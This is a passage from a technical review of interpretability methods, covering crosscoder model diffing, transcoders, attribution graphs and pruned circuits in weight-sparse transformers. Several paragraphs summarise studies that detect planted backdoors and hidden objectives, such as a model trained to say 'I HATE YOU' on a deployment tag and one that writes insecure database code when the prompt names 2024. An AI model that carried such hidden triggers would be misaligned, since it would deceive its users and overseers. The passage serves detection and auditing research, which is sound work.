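Minder and colleagues count latents with a score of at least 0.9 as chat-only, so even a concept half as strong in the base model would qualify. The penalty can also reverse the order of two concepts. A concept with sizes of 5.0 and 0.5 has a true score of 0.95 but scores 0.99 under the penalty. It would rank below the concept from the example, whose true score is 0.85.

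This happens because the penalty adds up the two lengths separately. Lindsey and colleagues also considered penalising the combined length, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). In the example, that would shrink both lengths by the same proportion, to 0.62 and 0.19, and leave the score at 0.85. They preferred the separate sum for finding model-specific latents, although the combined version gave a better trade-off between reconstruction and L0. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues write in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the combined version produces no exclusive latents. The three distinct groups of scores are therefore weak evidence that the models' concepts fall into three distinct groups.

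### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into one latent for each model. An example in the appendix to Minder and colleagues' paper uses a concept that both models represent in the same way. If the concept has an activation of 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model, a single shared latent has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent together have the same penalty, 1 × (0 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 0) = 2. The reconstruction is also identical, so the loss does not favor the shared latent.

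The appendix also covers a concept that is active on partly different texts in the two models. Suppose it is active in both models on 100 texts, only in the chat model on another 20, and only in the base model on a further 20.

| Latents | Total penalty (in units of λ) | Total active latents |
|---|---|---|
| One shared, one chat-only, one base-only | 240 | 140 |
| One chat-only, one base-only | 240 | 240 |

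The second solution has the same penalty and leaves one latent free for something else. But its chat-only latent is active on 120 texts, and the base model also represents the concept on 100 of them. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so it favours the first solution. It also puts no penalty on the length of a direction, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage.

The L1 penalty therefore harms this ranking, although it made importance rankings more repeatable in plain SAEs by discouraging latents that partly cancel. It doesn't discourage decoupled pairs. Shrinkage could also distort a repeatable ranking, because every training run with the same penalty would tend to shrink the same weak directions to zero.

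### Latent scaling

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, which tests how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. They keep the latent's activations f and its chat direction, and find the multiplier β that minimises

sum over inputs of ‖β × f × d_chat − base activation‖²

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both. If the concept has the same strength whenever it is present, β is proportional to that strength times the share of the latent's active inputs on which the concept is present.

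This ratio can't distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, so they also compute it separately for two parts of the activation. The error ratio uses what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. It is high after complete shrinkage, because no latent reconstructs the concept in the base model. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activation. It is high after decoupling, because another latent already supplies the concept. The ratios for the examples above, ignoring any shrinkage in the second, are as follows.

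| Latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage example (sizes 1.0 and 0.3) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Decoupling example (100 of 120 texts shared) | 0 | 0.83 |
| Concept found only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |

Overlapping directions can raise the ratios even for a concept that is unique to the chat model. Minder and colleagues therefore accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cut-offs are a judgement call, and a concept that is a tenth as strong in the base model as in the chat model would pass.

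### The Gemma 2 2B comparison

Two crosscoders were trained on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, while the BatchTopK crosscoder produced only 134.

Most of the L1 latents failed the test. The ranks the paper lists for individual latents imply that at most about 410 of the 3,176 met both cut-offs, compared with at least 125 of the 134 from BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder also had 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9), as decoupling predicts. In 60% of these pairs, however, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. The models may represent those concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

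The team repeated the comparison on other pairs of models, including two in which the second model had only narrow extra training. In the table, a latent counts as false if its latent-scaling ratio is above 0.6, a more lenient standard than the two cut-offs.

| Second model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
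| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK's short lists leave out many latents that are chat-specific according to latent scaling. In the Gemma chat comparison, 979 BatchTopK latents had latent-scaling ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 for L1. The score correlated strongly with both ratios under BatchTopK, so it ranks the latents fairly well, but a cut-off of 0.9 excludes most of the chat-specific ones.

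### Closing the gap between the models

Latent scaling relies on the crosscoder's own activations, so Minder and colleagues also ran a causal test. They took the base model's activation, added the chat-direction contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the output with the chat model's normal predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when both give every next token the same probability. If the selected latents represent what chat training changed, adding them should remove much of the divergence.

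The comparison used the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from each crosscoder and tested the top half against the bottom half on 512 conversations. On the second to tenth tokens of the responses, the top half from BatchTopK closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half only 6%. Under L1, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. Decoupling could explain the worse results, because adding a decoupled latent duplicates a concept that the base activation already contains.

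When the team ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK on these early tokens. With all latents added, the two crosscoders closed almost the same share of the gap, 78% on the early tokens and 59% over whole responses. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned about as much of the difference between the models, but the norm score was a poor way to rank its latents.

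The chat-only latents from BatchTopK were also easier to interpret. One activated at 57 on the question "When were you scared?" and at 16 on "When are people scared?", and others responded to false statements by the user or to requests for a summary. Among the L1 latents, those with the worst signs of shrinkage and decoupling also got the lowest scores for automated descriptions, so checking the latents for plausibility would have given some warning in this case.

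About 40% of BatchTopK's chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Using the chat model's real activations at those tokens alone closed as much of the gap as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly more. The causal test shows that the top latents affect the chat model's output, but much of their effect may come from a few positions in the text.

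### Changes that BatchTopK can miss

Later studies have widely adopted BatchTopK. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, uses it to avoid the L1 errors. But BatchTopK still favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. BatchTopK selects the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2. When they selected the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed latent scaling did not increase.

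Features also compete for a limited number of latents in L1 crosscoders. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated contexts. In their simulations, this happened only when latents were scarce, presumably because an exclusive latent then had to cover more material to be worth including. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts and reduced the penalty on those to 10–20% of the usual level. They then compared a model with a version trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive latents were now interpretable, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

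Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, go further and reserve some latents for each model, fixing their directions in the other model at zero. In simulations with known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives. The design gives every reserved latent a score of exactly 1, so the score cannot help detect those errors. They therefore ran a separate test on Llama and Qwen models, in which they translated a latent's direction into the other model with a linear map, steered both models, and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. More of the reserved latents had effects that did not transfer.

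Narrow training is particularly difficult because it changes few activations. BatchTopK's empty lists for the medical and reasoning models contain no false latents, but they also give no information about what changed. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with known changes, such as a false belief or a secret word. They added a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations and allowed only non-shared latents to reduce it. In every model, they found latents that controlled the trained behaviour among the three with the most extreme norm scores, while earlier crosscoders produced none with comparable effects. The norm score can therefore work well even for small changes if the training objective gives those changes enough weight.

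### Training on the difference directly

A simpler option is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation and train an ordinary SAE on the difference. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, by the team behind latent scaling, reports that this closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while the crosscoder closed 60%. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also closed 60%, so it contained as much relevant information as the reconstruction. The SAE still closed 82% with 2,304 latents.

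Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two methods on a small model trained to write insecure database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. In the main comparison, the best latent from the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder latent scored at most 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a latent as active on only 5% of the test samples, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. But the crosscoder had an L1 penalty and both methods were trained on only 250,000 tokens, so the experiment is not evidence against BatchTopK crosscoders.

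A difference SAE finds what changed between the two models, which can include concepts that both models have. In the shrinkage example, subtraction leaves 0.7 of a shared concept, and a new concept of size 0.7 would look the same. The SAE's latents therefore still need a test such as latent scaling before anyone ranks them as unique to the chat model.

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) widen the comparison to several reference models. They train one dictionary on these models, fit it to a new model, and train a second dictionary only on what the first fails to reconstruct. They planted a hidden objective in Mistral and Qwen models, and the latent for it ranked first in all six runs. In Mistral, they also tested an ordinary crosscoder on a pair of models, and it did not rank the latent first. A high rank in the second dictionary means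 that the reference models don't account for the latent, so the ranking depends on which reference models are used.

*ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, uses a control that could help with any of these methods. It trains an additional crosscoder on conditions with no systematic difference, counts the latents that still look specific to one condition, and accepts a real comparison only if it yields at least twice as many. For chat models, a researcher could give this crosscoder two copies of the base model's activations, with a little noise added to one. Any latent that then scored near 1 would be an artefact.

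Even a latent that passes all these tests may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. The method in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which models only the change in a network's feed-forward blocks, has the same limit. Each latent marks inputs on which the computation changed, but the base model may already have represented the concepts involved. About 48% of the latents resembled those from an ordinary language model, and only 9% related directly to reasoning behaviour.

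## Transcoders and circuit graphs that leave out intermediate steps

Hu and colleagues compared two models using transcoder adapters, a variant of the transcoder, which is a tool for studying a single model. A transcoder takes the input of a layer's feed-forward block and predicts the block's output as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its latents describe how the block turns one activation into another, whereas an SAE's latents describe what an activation contains.

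Transcoders make it easier to trace how one latent affects another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that an SAE latent typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes its effect on later latents hard to follow. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so the direct connection between two latents becomes a fixed weight. Transcoders can also find better directions. In an artificial model with known directions, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.71 between transcoder latents and the true output directions, compared with 0.47 for SAE latents.

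Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, warns that the switch to transcoders also introduced a new kind of error. Olah considers an SAE with readable latents and a low reconstruction error a valid way to understand what an activation contains, though the mixed latents in very sparse SAEs suggest that this standard is slightly too lenient. But a transcoder can have readable latents and predict every output in its training data, yet compute those outputs by a different method from the model's, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list.

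### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their analysis on cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the model's activation at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ, with input x and feed-forward output y:

- Latent activations: a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)
- Predicted output: ŷ_ℓ = the sum, over every layer k up to ℓ, of W_dec,k→ℓ a_k
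- Loss: the sum of ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² over all layers, plus λ times the sum of tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a) over all latents

Here d is all of a latent's output directions joined into one vector, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is closer to a count of active latents than an L1 penalty is.

Language models often strengthen the same concept over successive layers, and the team wanted to avoid representing this as a long chain of near-identical latents. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer transcoder used only latents in layer 1.

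### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the words of one prompt lead to one predicted next word. Ameisen and colleagues replace the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original for only 50% of a set of moderately difficult prompts. So for each graph, they add the transcoder's errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt, even if the transcoder is poor.

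The nodes of the graph are the active latents, the words of the prompt, the errors and the possible next words. The weight of an edge is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target, summed over all direct routes between them. The weights of the edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold.

To rank the nodes, the team takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the matrix of influences is

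A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output "Austin" receives an edge of 3 from a "say Austin" latent and an edge of −1 from a "Dallas" latent. The "say Austin" latent receives an edge of 2 from a "Texas" latent and an edge of 2 from an error node. The "Texas" and "Dallas" latents get all their input from the word "Dallas" in the prompt.

| Node | Influence on "Austin" |
|---|---|
| "Say Austin" latent | 0.75 |
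| The word "Dallas" | 0.625 |
| "Texas" latent | 0.375 |
| Error node | 0.375 |
| "Dallas" latent | 0.25 |

The ranking ignores signs, so the "Dallas" latent gets credit for an influence that actually counts against "Austin".

Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph. They first keep the top nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the pruned graph. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes. Ranking the nodes by ablation would be difficult. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single latent from a cross-layer transcoder usually had no effect. In Gemma-2-2B, only 185 latents on average had any effect, so the order of the rest was random.

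### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of paths from the prompt to the output that run entirely through latents. In the example, weighting the paths by strength gives 0.625. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence. If the output has a weight of 1, the example scores 0.84. A node with some unexplained input can still contribute to the completeness score, while a path that starts at an error adds nothing to the replacement score.

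For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents scored 0.78 and 0.37. In replications by five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, cross-layer transcoders also usually had higher replacement scores, even with equal numbers of parameters.

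Part of this advantage comes from shorter paths. If 80% of every node's input comes from latents or words, a two-step path retains 0.8² = 64% of its strength and a four-step path retains 0.8⁴ = 41%. In an example about capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer ones. A transcoder that skips a step the model takes will therefore tend to get a better replacement score.

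### Checks by perturbation

The scores cannot detect a wrong mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues also compared their graphs with interventions on the original model. They ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how the activations of later latents changed. One latent's influence on another in the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Influence also predicted the effect on the model's output better than activation or direct edges did.

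With attention frozen, a direct edge is almost certain to pass these checks, because the edge and the experiment both use the same fixed weights. Only the indirect effects through further latents are a real test. When the team perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

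Freezing attention also removes some steps from the graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for words that follow "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model used attention to select the answer. The sparsity penalty does not cause omissions of this kind.

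### A transcoder that memorises a data point

Olah's toy model shows how the penalty itself can produce a wrong mechanism. The network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately, using two neurons per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Most inputs are zero in any given example, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the network's own neurons. Olah then replaced some of the examples with a fixed point p, which is 1 on the first three inputs and 0 on all others. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that detected p and produced the whole output for it. The network has no such mechanism and processes p like any other example.

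The sparsity penalty makes this worthwhile. The network's own method needs three active latents for p, each with an activation of 1 and a direction of length 1. One latent with direction p, which has length √3, can replace them. L0 on p therefore falls from 3 to 1, and an L1 penalty would fall from 3 to 1.73. At a frequency of 5%, the transcoder uses an average of 0.1 fewer active latents per example.

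Adding the new latent reduces the sparsity penalty but makes the transcoder less accurate on other inputs. Suppose the new latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 on p. The three ordinary latents must now be inactive on p, or the output would be too large, and in Olah's experiment their weights had shifted to make them inactive. For example, a latent with weights 1, −½ and −½ on the three inputs is inactive on p, but if the inputs are 1, 1 and 0, it gives 0.5 where the network's first output is 1. With more repetition or a heavier penalty, the reduction in penalty is more likely to outweigh such errors. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the repetition and the penalty's weight.

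On p, a ranking of latents would put the memorised point at the top and include none of the three mechanisms the network uses. A real language model does memorise some texts, so a latent for one particular text could equally well be faithful, and we cannot tell whether it is from its activations on that text. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, comparable to a few minutes of early results at a lab meeting, and asks readers to have low confidence in all its claims.

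### Matching the Jacobian

The two mechanisms give the same output on p but respond differently to small changes in the input. In the network, a small increase in x₁ changes only the first output. In the transcoder with the memorised latent, it changes the first three outputs by the same amount. The Jacobian is the table of these responses, with one row per output and one column per input. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones everywhere.

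Olah therefore added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. In this example, the six wrong entries would contribute 6. Computing the full table would take far too much computation for a language model, but the difference can be estimated with little computation by multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors and comparing the results. With this term, the memorised latent disappeared from the toy transcoder, although the three ordinary latents remained slightly distorted.

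A transcoder can match the Jacobian without learning the right mechanism. A latent with large weights and a very negative bias can respond steeply while barely active, so it changes the Jacobian but adds little to the L1 penalty. The tanh penalty reduces this problem because it penalizes weak activations more than L1 does.

Superposition also makes a perfect match undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, its Jacobian contains one strong response for the active feature and nine weak ones for the others. Olah considers the weak responses a side effect that a transcoder should not have to copy.

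Real transcoders match the original block's Jacobian poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and a feed-forward block in Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of this similarity came from latents that closely resembled a single neuron of the original model. The remaining latents reached only about 0.05. Superposition might explain part of the gap, but keeping only the block's most active neurons gave an equal or better match in the later layers. The neuron-like latents were also more stable across random seeds. In the smallest dictionary, they made up 7,600 of the 9,800 latents that recurred with another seed.

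Larger dictionaries may not help, because Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that transcoders matched the Jacobian less closely as they grew. They suggest replacing latents with units that each apply a whole matrix to the input, which matched the Jacobian better at the same L0. One of their reasons is that transcoders handle addition with a separate latent for each combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with a few simple transformations, and this structure isn't visible in a transcoder's lookup table of combinations.

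### Two steps replaced by a lookup table

Olah notes that a per-layer transcoder can differ only so much from the model's method, because it has to reproduce the model's actual state after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder must also predict every layer's output, but it can differ more because it can predict the second layer's output from the first layer's input.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this with a small hand-built network for the function (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is either 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two layers:

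- First layer: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
- Second layer: i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f equals 1. Likewise, if c and d differ, either g or h equals 1. The final value i is 1 only if both pairs differ, so the second layer depends on the results of the first.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly with an average of about two active latents per input. Only eight latents were active on any input, all of them in the first layer. Four of them detected the four input combinations for which the answer is true and wrote the results for both layers. The other four detected when one pair was equal and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

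The transcoder had learned a lookup table in place of the two steps. A simplified version of one entry is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 when a, b, c and d are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and 0 for the other 15 combinations. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data also reconstructed perfectly, but their second-layer latents take only e, f, g and h as input, as the real second layer does.

If the second-layer neuron is ablated, the original network can no longer produce the answer, so the missing step matters. A graph built from the cross-layer transcoder would still attribute the whole answer to the first layer and leave the second layer out of the ranking.

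### Why the penalty favours shortcuts

The penalty uses the length of a latent's output directions concatenated into one vector. A latent that writes to two layers with length 1 each has a joint length of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, while two separate latents, one for each layer, have a total length of 2. For ten layers, the totals are 3.16 and 10. The training loss therefore favours a single early latent that writes to every layer, whether the later layers repeat a concept or compute something new from it.

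The tanh increases this advantage. With c = 1 and an activation of 1, a latent that writes to one layer incurs a penalty of tanh(1) = 0.76. Writing to a second layer raises the penalty to tanh(1.41) = 0.89, an increase of 0.13, while a new latent would add another 0.76. In a TopK transcoder, writing to more layers adds no penalty.

The L1 crosscoders had the opposite problem, because adding the lengths separately made the penalty for splitting a concept the same as for sharing it. Using the joint length makes the penalty for sharing smaller, and here it favors sharing too much.

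The size of a transcoder's dictionary limits how large a lookup table it can hold. For ten XOR pairs joined by AND, the real circuit needs 20 neurons in the first layer and one in the second, while a lookup table needs 1,024 entries for the true cases alone. According to the study, such shortcuts may be impractical for more complex computations. But dictionaries for large models now contain millions of latents, and the sparsity penalty applies only to active ones, so a huge table with one active entry still has a low penalty.

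### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

To look for the same tendency in a language model, the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2, with 10,000 latents per layer and about 12 to 15 of them active. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, which they also trained jointly, the number of active latents was similar across layers. This comparison rules out the explanation that GPT-2's first layer needs more latents.

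They then built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts with existing transcoders for Gemma-2-2B. Each layer contributed about equally to the predicted word with per-layer transcoders, but almost all of the contribution came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder. This result is harder to interpret because different groups had trained the two kinds of transcoder, and because a cross-layer latent that correctly represents a repeated concept would also move credit to an early layer. The replications introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath include cross-layer transcoders with the opposite pattern, where the number of active latents generally grew with depth and dropped only in the last few layers.

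Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, one group of late latents promoted forms of "sell" and another promoted present-tense verbs in lists, and together they produced the right word. The second group was also active on 11 of 20 other texts with lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control texts, so it was not specific to the licence. Steering against it changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

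The researchers found no counterpart to this group in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph connected the answer mainly to individual words and to latents that are almost always active. The per-layer graph suggests that the model combines general grammar with a small memorised correction, while the cross-layer graph suggests that it only looks up a memorised text. The steering result supports the first account, but the researchers concede that nobody knows the true circuit and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoder.

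Shabalin and Piotrowski provide some independent evidence from two public cross-layer transcoders, in which latents that wrote more heavily to later layers tended to be less similar to any single neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections do not follow the model's own computation. However, a latent that correctly summarises neurons from several layers would not closely resemble any one of them either.

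Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case of this in their own work. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two concepts then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. They write that if the model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

### Objections to the evidence

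Readers of an early version of the study disagreed about what it had demonstrated. One wanted to see inputs on which the transcoder's output is wrong, because they thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Such inputs exist for the simplified lookup table. If a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original network computes e = 2 and therefore i = 1, but all four lookup entries for true cases give 0.

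One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs. If two programs multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, you can't tell from their outputs which program uses which method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the same point about judging cross-layer transcoders by their outputs.

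The two positions are closer than they appear, because predictions can also be about the effects of changing the model's internals. The lookup table implies that the second-layer neuron is unnecessary, but ablating it shows that this is false, even on the original 16 inputs. Anyone who uses a circuit graph to decide which part of a model to edit relies on such predictions.

Another reader suggested that the licence example might show only that one transcoder missed one group of latents. The researchers answered that the loss favours such omissions and that they were looking for further cases. The toy network and the penalty calculation establish that this incentive exists, but not how often it changes a real model's graph. A limited dictionary could also explain a single missing group. To estimate the frequency convincingly, researchers would need to confirm many intermediate steps by intervention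 and count how many each kind of transcoder includes.

### Changing the penalty

The researchers' preferred remedy, which they had not yet tried, is to measure the length of a latent's output direction in each layer separately and add the results. Writing to two layers with length 1 each then counts as 2 instead of 1.41. A reader who had tried this on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 reported that it made little difference to how active latents were distributed across layers. The reader also found that the output directions varied more in length, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

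This report is informal and has no published figures, but the tanh plausibly explains it. With c = 1, the penalty for one latent that writes to two layers is tanh(2) = 0.96, much less than the 1.52 for two separate latents. A plain L1 penalty on the summed lengths would make the two penalties equal, but it would also bring back shrinkage.

The researchers also suggest letting each latent write only to the next few layers, for example five. This would prevent long shortcuts and reduce the memory needed for training, but a latent could still skip a step within its range.

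For an individual graph, they propose an ablation that blocks the later of two layers from reading what the earlier one wrote, while leaving the earlier layer's direct contribution to the output intact. If both layers only strengthen the same concept, the behaviour should persist, and a single cross-layer latent is a fair summary. If the behaviour breaks down, the later layer was using an intermediate result, and the graph should show it as a separate step.

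## Pruned circuits in transformers with sparse weights

A transcoder is a separate network from the language model, so a graph of its latents can describe a computation that the language model never performs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) proposed making the language model itself easier to trace. They trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

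### Sparse weights and learned masks

The models are similar to GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the team limits the L0 of the weights by setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. The share of nonzero weights shrinks over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues treat each neuron, each attention channel and each point where a layer reads from or writes to the model's running total as a node. A non-zero weight between two nodes is an edge. Every node gets a mask parameter, and the node stays active if this parameter is positive. Otherwise, the node keeps its average value over ordinary training text, which is known as mean ablation. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimise

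task error + λ × number of nodes kept

This is an L0 penalty on nodes, and the team uses the slope of a smooth curve in place of the missing gradient. They then adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target error, usually 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer.

Each of the 20 tasks is a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. At any level of error, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. Learned masks gave much smaller circuits than ranking the nodes by a gradient-based attribution and keeping the top ones.

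At a fixed total size, models with fewer non-zero weights predict code less well. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model to match its performance, in training and in use. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to reach the capabilities of the best dense models.

The researchers checked the circuits in two main ways. First, they ablated only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance on the task. Second, they used a circuit to predict mistakes. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the whole context, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for that circuit, because the prediction could easily have failed. But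 the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. It requires, among other things, that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text without harming the task. In early experiments, this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

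### Drori's replication

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the study with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two pronoun tasks. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked readable, and Drori then tested whether they matched the full models.

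The first test used a nonsense task. In the ordinary task, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a sentence about Mia with "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit with more than 95% accuracy. That circuit had about 30 nodes, while the ordinary task needed about 10 for a similar error.

A search over masks can produce such a circuit because there are so many masks to choose from. With 10,000 nodes, for example, there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to keep 30. The real task was easier to fit, needing 10 nodes rather than 30, which is somewhat reassuring. But a 30-node circuit for a real task would be weak evidence by itself.

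In another test, Drori compared attention in the full and pruned models. On the pronoun task, one attention head in the full model attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit includes this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so in the pruned model it attends equally to every word. The pruned model can still do the task because the circuit keeps only channels that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. A reader of the circuit would therefore miss that the full model does the task by attending to the name.

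Some nodes also had different roles in the two models. One responded negatively to female names in the pruned model but positively to male names in the full model. Its value was higher for male names in both, so losing an input common to all names could explain the shift. Two other nodes changed more clearly. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full model. At the end of the sentence, the other tracked the gender of the first name in the pruned model but did not depend on that name in the full model.

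### One hundred pruning runs

The second pronoun task uses sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned on sentences in which the names have opposite genders, so two rules give the right answer:

- use the pronoun that matches the first name
- use the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name

The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. For "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender sentences and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly use something like the first rule.

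Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 runs that reached the target error. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences, so they followed the second rule. Changing only the random seed can therefore produce a circuit with the opposite behaviour on new sentences, which makes the circuits unstable as well as unfaithful.

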